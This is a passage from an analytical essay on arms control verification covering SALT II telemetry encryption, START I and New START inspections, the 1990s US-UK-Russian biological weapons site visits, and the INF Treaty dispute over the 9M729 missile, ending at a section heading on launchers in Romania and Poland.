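An understanding attached to SALT II let both sides encrypt telemetry, but barred them from deliberately withholding it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Whether Soviet encryption of a particular channel broke the rule therefore depended on what American analysts could learn without that channel's data, and only the Americans knew that.

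The Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry from its missile tests in the mid-1970s, after its spies found out how much American satellites could pick up. The CIA, which had spent vast sums on those satellites, wanted a complete ban on encryption. Other parts of the government thought the United States might want to encrypt its own tests some day, and the American delegation never formally proposed a ban. In 1979 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, promised that Moscow would not encrypt information essential to verification, but this left Moscow to decide which information was essential.

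SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. By the early 1980s American officials believed that the Soviet Union was testing two, and the American press reported that the telemetry from some tests of the second, the SS-X-25, was fully encrypted. The United States took complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential body for such disputes. The Soviets reportedly asked in response which data the Americans needed, and which of that data they believed the Soviets were encrypting.

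The question was reasonable given the wording of the rule, but the Americans did not answer it in full. A full answer would have shown Moscow which signals the United States could intercept, how it analysed them and how much it depended on them, and Moscow could have used that information to choose what to encrypt next. In January 1984 President Reagan put encryption on a list of alleged Soviet violations that he sent to Congress, although the Senate had never ratified SALT II and the understanding had no legal force.

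SIPRI doubts that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry to hide a forbidden missile, because open encryption drew attention to the tests and the United States had other ways to observe them. Ordinary military secrecy or a wish to push Washington into ratifying the treaty would explain the encryption just as well.

In 1985, SIPRI saw three possible solutions: the two sides could ban encryption completely, avoid limits that require telemetry to check, or ratify SALT II and negotiate over which data mattered. It preferred a ban, and the two governments adopted one in START I, the 1991 treaty that first cut their long-range nuclear forces. They agreed not to encrypt telemetry or deny access to it in other ways. A complete ban made it much safer to complain, because the accuser only had to point out that a signal was encrypted, which the tester already knew, and did not have to explain what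 it had hoped to learn.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

START I also covered missiles carried on trucks and trains. The United States first proposed banning them because it could not reliably find or count them. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on a limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, with at most 250 spare missiles and 110 spare launchers. The Americans still feared that Moscow would build more missiles than it declared and hide the extra ones.

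Their remedy was to count the missiles at the factory. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes a fence around the entire plant, with a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage. Inspectors at the gate had scales and other measuring devices. The parties recorded each mobile missile's serial number in a shared database and notified each other when missiles moved. Inspectors who later visited a base could check the serial numbers there against the database. To build up a hidden stock, the Soviet Union would have needed another factory or a way around the gate.

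American inspectors had been at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, since 1988 under the INF Treaty. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the Pershing II, which the treaty banned. The two countries had similar inspection rights but different forces. START I treated the American Peacekeeper as a mobile missile, although the United States deployed it only in silos. Russia continued to build mobile missiles after the United States had stopped making the Peacekeeper, so Washington learned much more from monitoring factory gates than Moscow did.

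Even at Votkinsk, inspectors had less and less to see. Soviet factories had built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but by the late 2000s Russia was adding fewer than ten. One American inspector called the work monotonous and said months could pass without a missile to inspect.

In the talks on a successor treaty, Russia pressed for looser rules on mobile missiles, partly because the existing rules affected only Russian forces. The United States was willing to loosen them. According to the Congressional Research Service, fifteen years of counting had given the United States far more confidence in its figures, and Russia had little reason to hide spare missiles when it might struggle to fill its quota. The gate monitoring ended when START I expired on 5 December 2009.

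The Russian complaint was accurate, but it omitted the reason for the inspectors at the factory gate. Without them, Russia would have known more about American missiles in silos than the United States knew about Russian missiles on trucks. As long as one side's forces were easier to watch, the treaty could not fully provide both equal access and equal knowledge.

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, replaced monitoring at the factory gate with advance notice. A party had to tell the other at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which gave the other party a chance to observe it by satellite. The treaty also extended the serial-number system from mobile missiles to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it limited.

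The two sides also reduced the telemetry exchange. START I limited total throw-weight and credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads, usually the largest number its owner had tested on it, so flight data bore directly on compliance. New START had no throw-weight limit and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Neither side needed telemetry to check any of the treaty's limits, and they agreed that each would share data from the same number of launches, at most five a year. In effect, they adopted SIPRI's second option for dealing with this problem. Equal numbers of launches still do not guarantee equal information, since a test of a new missile reveals more than another flight of a familiar one.

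### One missile at a time

New START set three limits for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, including empty launchers. Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead toward the 1,550 limit, however many it could carry.

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten of them went to bases with operational missiles, submarines or bombers, and the other eight to places such as storage and repair sites. Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), by American, Russian and German specialists, explains how a warhead count worked. On arrival at a missile or submarine base, the inspectors received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. They then chose one missile and counted.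 The host could put covers over the warheads to hide their design, provided that the inspectors could still count them. (Proving that an object under a cover is a real warhead is a separate and harder problem.)

The inspections were good at discouraging a large breach but rather poor at ruling out a small one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a country has 500 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 25 of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles a year at random have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 25 within a year and a 92% chance within five years. If only five missiles carry extra warheads, the chances fall to about 10% and just under 40%. The odds would be lower for missiles on submarines, which spend much of their time at sea.

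Through 2019 both sides regularly used all the inspections they were allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* counted 294 inspections by early 2019, along with 17,516 notifications of changes to the two sides' forces.

### Fifty-six tubes and 41 bombers

The deadline for meeting the limits was 5 February 2018. Russia announced that it had met them. But it said the United States had got under the launcher limit partly by converting 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers in a way that Russia could not confirm.

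The United States had far more launchers to remove than Russia did. Under START I, it would have had to cut the missile section out of a submarine before the tubes stopped counting. New START was much less demanding. A party could convert a launcher so that it could not launch missiles, or a bomber so that it could not carry nuclear weapons, and then remove it from the total. The treaty's protocol required the party to do this so "that the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion". If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting party had to demonstrate it. Russia could therefore confirm the results of US conversions, but neither party had the right to reject the other's procedure.

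The US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, understood from enquiries he made in 2018 that the Navy had removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the tube covers shut. Russia objected that a crew could undo this work. The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes remained disabled for as long as the treaty was in force.

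Podvig first thought that Russia's case probably had some merit. He argued that if a tube can hold a missile again once someone replaces the generator and unbolts the cover, it is an empty launcher and belongs in the total of 800. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. On 18 April 2018 he added a correction after a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of conversion procedures. A party could use any procedure on the list, including removing the gas generator. Podvig concluded that Russia's case was perhaps weaker than he had thought, though he still saw some merit in it.

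He found the bombers harder to judge, because no bomber conversion is truly irreversible. Much depends on a socket that connects a nuclear weapon to equipment inside the aircraft, and inspectors struggle to confirm that the equipment is gone. The third Russian complaint was about four "training silos" that the United States had left out of its count. He mostly sided with the Americans, because the silos could not launch anything. The Air Force had once offered public tours of one, so he thought showing it to the Russians should be easy.

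Russian inspectors could confirm that a converted tube would not launch a missile that day, but they could not rule out that the Navy would convert it back after a crisis began or the treaty ended. The parties had dealt with a similar worry about four older Trident submarines that now carried conventional cruise missiles. The treaty gave Russia an initial exhibition of those submarines and up to six further inspections to check that nobody had converted them back. By 2023, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, the two governments had worked out additional procedures for the 56 disputed tubes, although the dispute over the bombers remained unresolved.

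Podvig saw little military importance in the tubes, because the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles without them. But they mattered a good deal for the treaty's limit on launchers and bombers. In September 2022 the United States declared exactly 800, the most the treaty allowed. Including the 97 disputed ones would have raised the total to 897, 12% over the limit.

### The inspections stop

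In March 2020 the two sides agreed to pause New START inspections because of the pandemic. They continued to exchange data and notifications, and in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, they extended it for five years.

The next dispute was over access to sites, which Moscow closed to American inspectors on 8 August 2022 after Washington gave notice of an inspection. Russian officials said that sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine kept their inspectors from getting visas and travelling to the United States, which gave the Americans "unilateral advantages". The Biden administration replied that the Russian inspectors had valid visas, usable routes for their aircraft and the option of commercial flights. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) sets out both versions.

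The two governments were due to discuss the matter in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting a day before it was to start. A Russian deputy foreign minister said the decision came from "the political level", according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. In January 2023 the State Department said it could no longer certify Russian compliance.

On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the treaty did not provide for. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped supplying data and notifications. The United States stopped supplying its own data in March and its notifications in June, and it closed its sites to Russian inspectors.

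Russia had one objection besides travel. Ukraine had attacked bases that housed Russian strategic forces, and Moscow said Ukraine had used American intelligence to do it. Moscow called the American request to inspect the same kind of site "openly cynical". This is an unusually direct case of the transparency-security trade-off, because Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming, and an inspector might learn something of immediate use to that country. The record doesn't show whether that fear drove the decision or merely helped to justify it.

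### What satellites can count

The last figures the two sides exchanged date from 1 September 2022. The final column gives the Deep Cuts Commission's view of what each side could check afterwards using only national technical means.

| New START limit | United States | Russia | Checking from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total | 800 | 759 | High confidence |
| 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 659 | 540 | Perhaps somewhat less confidence |
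| 1,550 deployed warheads | 1,420 | 1,549 | Confidence declines without inspections |

Silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to count, but a missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or several. Satellites were also of limited help with the disputed tubes, because both sides agreed on the number of tubes but disagreed about which ones counted under the treaty.

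Each government complained mainly about a limit that the other had reached or nearly reached. The United States was at the launcher limit, and Russia disputed 97 exclusions from the American count. Russia was one warhead below the warhead limit, and American satellites could not check its count. Even a small counting error could have put either country over its limit.

Despite almost five years without inspections, the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 still expressed high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. Further details went into a classified annex. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it was keeping to the limits but declined to discuss the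 American concern.

The State Department acknowledged that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections and data exchanges, which fits the odds calculated above. Russia had the same difficulty checking American warheads, and the American decision to withhold data made it worse.

### Did unequal information end the treaty?

There is a good case that the treaties limited both sides' forces even though the same rules gave each side different information for decades. Before START I took effect, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range forces. Both later met New START's limits on time. The Federation of American Scientists also saw signs in the treaty data that Russia had reduced the number of warheads on some of its missiles to stay within the limit, so the treaty was apparently constraining Russia in practice.

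The conversion dispute did not prevent the extension of New START either. In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington said that Moscow would not discuss an extension until the United States dealt with the conversions. Putin later offered one without conditions, and the two governments agreed to it in 2021 while the dispute continued. Russia evidently disliked the American conversion procedure but thought the treaty worth keeping.

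Russia's later conduct supports the same conclusion. By suspending the treaty, Russia gave up its right to inspect the tubes and to use the additional procedures for checking them. If its main worry had been that the Navy would refit the tubes, it would have had a strong reason to keep inspecting, unless it thought that opening its own bases in return had become too dangerous.

Bugos quotes several specialists who blamed the war in Ukraine for Russia's suspension of New START. Heather Williams, of a Washington research institute, thought Russia had tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine, and the Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy called the suspension a political decision. The Deep Cuts Commission describes the suspension as a break with the practice, dating back to Brezhnev, of keeping strategic arms control separate from other disputes.

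The war in Ukraine seems to explain the end of inspections much better than the dispute over converted launch tubes does. Unequal information about the conversions still gave Moscow a legal argument, and in February 2023 its foreign ministry accused the United States of a "material breach" over them.

The long record also comes from a period when arsenals were so large that small errors mattered little. An undetected excess of 50 warheads is about 3% of a limit of 1,550, but it would be 17% of a limit of 300. At the lower limit, the two sides would probably need much better inspections than New START provided.

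### After the expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks began. Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China.

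Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a four-point declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and also addressed supplies of refined petroleum (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). By early December no negotiations had begun.

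Before the summit, Trump said he would propose inspections in the US, Russia and China as part of an agreement to cut their arsenals. China had recently rejected reports of talks on reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*.

Bringing in China would create a new imbalance. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites estimates that the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed warheads. That figure includes weapons stored at bomber bases, so it does not by itself show that either country has exceeded New START's limit. China has about 620 warheads, but by one estimate it has deployed only 34 and keeps the rest in storage. Inspectors who opened one missile at a time would learn a fair amount about American and Russian forces but very little about China's,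 and New START did not limit stored warheads.

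## Biological weapons: the American, British and Russian site visits of the 1990s

In the disputes over New START, everyone agreed that a missile was a weapon. Biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops, are much harder to recognise, because a vaccine factory has the same kinds of fermenters and incubators as a weapons plant.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. According to slides from a 2013 talk at CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Britain's original draft provided for verification and banned weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

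The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and finished destroying its stocks in 1971, while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. In 1973 the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with about 45 sites, which used genetic engineering to develop deadlier germs and antibiotic-resistant ones. About 15% of Biopreparat's work was civilian, and it gave most employees a cover story. At the Koltsovo institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for the offensive work. An inspector who questioned one employee at random would have had less than a 1% chance of reaching one of the 30. However, a leading scientist in the programme thought that only very naive employees could have failed to guess its true purpose.

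Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik 1992) recounts that the United States accused Moscow every year from 1984. But the evidence was not detailed enough to act on until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

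Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet Union in May 1990. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, later described delivering the draft denial to a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that the programme existed but invited the Americans and British to visit.

### Salt mills and rusting bunkers

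David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, wrote the fullest account of them for VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*.

| Date | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Utah; Fort Detrick, Maryland; Pine Bluff, Arkansas; Salk Institute plant, Pennsylvania |
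| November 1992 | Russia | Pasechnik's former institute, now in St Petersburg |
| Autumn 1993 | Russia | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk, and Obolensk again |
| February 1994 | United States | Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island animal disease centre, New York |
| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

The American and British team of January 1991 looked for signs of weapons work done since 1975, and Pasechnik had told it where to look. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms of the visit, which gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo a technician said that the institute was studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted him. In Leningrad the hosts said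 that explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

Soviet visitors to the United States that December saw what remained of the pre-1969 American programme. At Pine Bluff they found fermenters, dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons. At Fort Detrick they found partly dismantled test chambers, and at Dugway they found working outdoor test grids, which the Americans had used for defensive work around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet team concluded that the United States had mothballed its weapons programme and could revive it.

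Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Alibekov, who had been on the Soviet team, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that his side had practised deception before and during the visits. Even so, an honest inspector could have asked the same question, because the owner of a derelict filling line might repair it. Russia later had a similar fear that the US Navy would refit its disabled Trident tubes.

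### The joint statement of September 1992

Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and in April he banned further weapons work. A report he had commissioned revealed that the military had developed bombs and rocket warheads to carry germs, but it did not satisfy the Americans. In August the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported that officials in Washington thought the most serious omission was an adequate account of Biopreparat.

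After another defector provided new information, the three governments met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. Their joint statement, published in full in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), treated civilian and military sites differently. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. After the initial visits, Russia could make comparable visits to American and British sites.

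For military sites, the governments agreed only to create a working group, which would consider visits with the same kinds of access "on a reciprocal basis", subject to the protection of confidential information. Other groups would discuss past weapons programmes and look for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. Russia therefore opened the civilian part of the programme at once and kept the right to bargain over the military part. American and British inspectors never got into a Russian military biological site.

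Even the civilian visits soon became less open than the parties had promised in the statement. A May 1993 agreement limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access. Because each round covered four sites, the parties also had to decide what counted as one site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list.

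The November 1992 visit to St Petersburg was formally a Russian inquiry with Western observers, but in practice the observers asked the questions and the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing improper in the institute's current work, which frustrated the observers.

In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that experts had visited five non-military Russian sites under the agreement (Hansard, 1994). At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they had found production halls hardened against attack, chambers for testing airborne germs, space for weapons-filling lines, and more containment than the current work required. These findings pointed to a weapons programme after 1975 but did not show whether it was still running.

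### Accusations as an entry requirement

Before each visit, the visiting side had to submit an "expression of concern" describing an apparent violation at the site. The Americans and British could draw on defectors and satellite pictures. Russia had a right to return visits, but it also had to name its suspicions to use that right, so Moscow had an incentive to make accusations whether or not it believed them.

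Evans Medical was on the Russian list because it supposedly made anthrax. In fact, it had packaged another agency's anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. The United States had, however, equipped Vigo to grow anthrax and fill weapons at the end of the Second World War. Kelly writes that the remains clearly dated from the 1940s, but nobody had paid to demolish them, so the Russians could cite them as evidence.

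Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that it admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Evans Medical, with help from a team of British government advisers, dealt with the Russian requests comfortably. But Evans packaged someone else's vaccine, so its success doesn't show that the visits posed no risk to Pfizer.

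### Rules of the road

After the 1994 visits, the negotiators tried to agree on "rules of the road" for the next ones. The rules limited each visit to two days, restricted what counted as a site, and required both sides to agree on the visit's objectives. At a meeting in London that April, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. In October, in Moscow, Russia presented its own programme, but the presentation fell well short of what the Americans and British expected.

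Reciprocal visits were also hard to balance. The parties had never settled whether Russia should host as many visits as the United States and Britain combined or as many as each of them. At four sites a round, seeing all of Biopreparat once would have taken about a dozen rounds, and in each round Russia would have been entitled to visit Western sites in return, where there was much less to explain.

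David Franz, an American army colonel with a doctorate in science, attended talks in Moscow that he thinks took place in October 1994. He recalled in an interview for the Virtual Biosecurity Center that the delegations haggled over how many laboratories one side could visit in exchange for one of its own, and over what the hosts could cover up. The chief American negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel to another room to work on a disputed passage because it was "only science", and they settled it in about twenty minutes. Franz came to believe that the Americans had tried too hard to extract a confession and should have brought more scientists.

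His story shows that the specialists could agree on technical wording. More specialists might not have saved the talks, though, because the delegations had kept the colonels out of the most important questions: the numbers, the secrets and the military sites.

According to CISSM, the Russian military and the officials who ran the arms industry used two demands to end the process. They wanted every rule and definition settled before anyone visited a military site, and they wanted access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Whenever Russia's diplomats made a concession, these officials reversed it. The last communication was a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the US secretary of state never answered.

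### A missing history or unequal access?

Kelly judged that the Trilateral Agreement, as the 1992 statement became known, had "failed dramatically", though he also called it a significant achievement. The visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and helped bring about Yeltsin's admission. Kelly said the agreement failed mainly because Russia never provided a complete account of its past and current work and never opened its military sites.

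With a full account, the inspectors could have compared declared quantities with the size of the fermenters, or asked to see where the equipment had gone. Without one, they had to compare what they saw with what defectors had told them, and Russia could not examine that evidence. They also sent their reports only to Washington and London. Kelly concedes that other intelligence influenced the technical judgements, and that Western experts disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

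One explanation is unequal access. Soviet visitors had been inside the military sites at Fort Detrick and Dugway, while the Americans and British saw only civilian sites at the edge of the Russian programme. Moscow could answer that the other two had used accusations it could not examine to force their way into its institutes, and that it was owed equal treatment. Kelly thought this demand for reciprocity began to erode Western confidence, because it turned an investigation of one country into an exchange of charges among three. He admitted that it also kept the visits going.

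Kelly's explanation seems to account better for why American and British suspicions lasted. More visits to civilian plants, or equal numbers of visits by each side, would have left the military laboratories unexplained. But a full account of past work would not necessarily have ended the accusations on both sides. The United States had published a great deal about its old programme, and the Soviet team still claimed that it was only mothballed. Unequal access better explains how Russia could stop the process while appearing to ask only for fairness.

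Yeltsin may not have been able to supply the missing history. According to the CISSM slides, he complained that his own deputies could not find out what was happening, and he promised to dismiss the generals responsible but never did. A government that cannot inspect its own military would struggle to let foreigners inspect it. The slides also include the possibility that Yeltsin was never serious.

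In late 2002 Kelly wrote that Russia and Iraq had both failed to account for their programmes, and that it was only "remotely possible" that either had truly ended them. But Iraq had suspended its programmes years earlier. Russia's silence about its past work was good evidence that it was hiding something about that work, but weaker evidence that it was still making weapons.

### Why the machines did not settle it

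Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difficulty to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, inspectors need a closer look. If the technology is also highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they place biological technology there from 1953 on.

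Equipment is weak evidence of a weapons program if vaccine plants often have it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to make weapons or vaccines. If 90% of weapons plants and 80% of vaccine plants have large fermenters, finding one raises the chance of a weapons plant only from 50% to 53%. If half of weapons plants but only 2% of vaccine plants have a chamber for spreading germs by explosion, finding one raises it to 96%. Hosts with a weapons program therefore had the most reason to hide the rooms that could have settled the question, and at Obolensk they fought hardest over the test chambers.

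Pfizer's reaction is to be expected when a technology has many civilian uses. Unlike a missile base, the company had trade secrets to protect. Its business depended on its fermenters and production methods, and it could not easily show what they were for without showing how they worked.

The theory does not fully explain the biological case. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and gave chemical and biological weapons the same scores. They rated both as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, rare in armed forces and widespread in civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, and they put chemical technology in a more hopeful category. Something besides the two scores must explain the difference, plausibly the politics of the drug industry.

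### The protocol of 2001 and the talks in 2026

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention had been negotiating an inspection protocol since 1995. In their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (The American Presidency Project, 1998), Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton urged them to finish it. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft. It also rejected the negotiations, which few governments had expected, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

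The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. Kelly names the drug industry's hostility after the Pfizer visits as a contributing factor. He also gives the American argument some support, since he thought no procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

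Jenni Rissanen, who had followed the negotiations in Geneva, replied in the same yearbook that American complaints about other countries' cheating strengthened the case for a verification system, because without one governments could only trade loose accusations. She found the American alternative inadequate because its voluntary procedures did not cover facilities and left the accused government in control of the area under investigation. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on American biodefence research that came close to the treaty's limits, and diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations.

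The visits of the 1990s support Mahley's doubts about detection, because even inspectors with a defector's directions could not establish what Russia was doing at the time. But the visits also turned up evidence of past violations, which weakens the case for doing without inspections. Russia and China still criticise the United States for the rejection. In a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they said that the United States had walked out when consensus was close, and complained about its biological laboratories abroad, as Russia had in 1994.

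Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's draft report proposes another group to discuss verification but would not create inspections. Members disagree about whether the results could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that at the August meeting the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" and Russia pressed its proposal for declarations about overseas military laboratories.

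By the end of that session the delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. The group works by consensus, so any of them can still block the whole report. Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions. The delegates will have five working days to finish at the last session, which is due to open in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

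## The INF Treaty: two accusations and evidence the other side could not check

In the dispute that ended the INF Treaty, neither side examined the equipment it accused the other of misusing, whereas American and British inspectors had at least entered some of the Soviet plants they suspected.

The 1987 treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The ban had no end date, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had finished destroying the missiles. After that, each government could rely only on its own intelligence.

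### One missile or two

The fullest public version of the American case is a statement from November 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats described two kinds of test of a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, Coats said, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile land launcher.

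Either kind of test could look legal on its own. The treaty let both countries test a naval or air-launched missile from land, provided they used a fixed launcher reserved for testing. It also allowed ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres. The American case therefore depended on showing that Russia had tested one missile in two ways, rather than two different missiles. That was hard to show, because Russia was also developing legal cruise missiles and testing them at the same site.

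Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. It learned only later in the testing that the missile was ground-launched. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this helped explain why the Obama administration had never published a "smoking gun", because the violation was less straightforward than a single long flight from a mobile launcher.

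The treaty's definition of range also made compliance harder to check. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance its owner had tested it to. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a missile that had never flown beyond 480 kilometres could still break the treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that one flight would rarely reveal the maximum, because cruise missiles can turn, change altitude and land with fuel left. Analysts would also want to know the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

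### What Washington told Moscow

The United States released its case in pieces over seven years.

| Date | Audience | What the United States disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Congress | Concern about the Russian tests |
| May 2013 | Russia | The same concern, in private talks |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | A briefing on the suspected violation |
| July 2014 | The public | A formal finding of a violation, without naming the missile |
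| By 2017 | Russia | The launcher's Russian designation, the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests |
| November 2017 | The public | The name 9M729 |
| November 2018 | The public | The two kinds of test |

Andrea Thompson, the State Department's top arms control official, said Washington had also shared its intelligence findings with Russia and allies, according to Seapower, an American naval magazine. But the United States published none of the underlying evidence and did not explain how it knew the two kinds of test involved the same missile.

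Moscow kept asking for more evidence. In TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that Washington had supplied no objective data about the alleged tests. Coats thought Russia was asking to find out how the United States had detected them. Both men could have been right, since an innocent government would ask to see the evidence, but so would a guilty one that wanted to know which source to shut down. The Americans had faced the same problem in the 1980s, when the Soviets asked which encrypted telemetry the United States needed.

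American reticence also left room for confusion. In his commentary *Saving the INF Treaty*, the Russian arms control specialist Mizin (2018) says Washington changed its story, first blaming one missile, then a second, and only later the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service attributes the early guesses to experts outside the government and notes that American officials had ruled out the first missile.

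### Russia's denial

According to Coats, Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its name. Ryabkov later insisted in Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range* that Russia had never denied the missile's existence. He also said that Russia had neither designed the 9M729 for a banned range nor tested it at one. Russia's main evidence was a launch on 18 September 2017 at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. According to TASS, Moscow claimed that the missile had flown to its maximum range, covering less than 480 kilometres.

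Mizin describes a different defence, which Russia gave at a meeting in December 2017. According to information available to him, the Americans named the missile and gave the date and place of a launch. The Russians replied that the tests were legal, citing the exemption for missiles not meant for use on land. But Russia was by then describing the 9M729 as a ground-launched missile, so the exemption could not cover it. The two defences are consistent only if the long flights the Americans had detected were of another missile, perhaps a naval one. Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about those flights.

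Some allies said they had their own evidence. *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* (Topychkanov, Kile and Davis) cites a Dutch government statement from November 2018 that it had independently confirmed the violation. NATO called a violation "the most plausible assessment" in July 2018 and endorsed the American finding that December. These judgments carry some weight, since several of the governments badly wanted to keep the treaty, but outsiders still could not examine the evidence behind them.

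### The launchers in Romania and Poland

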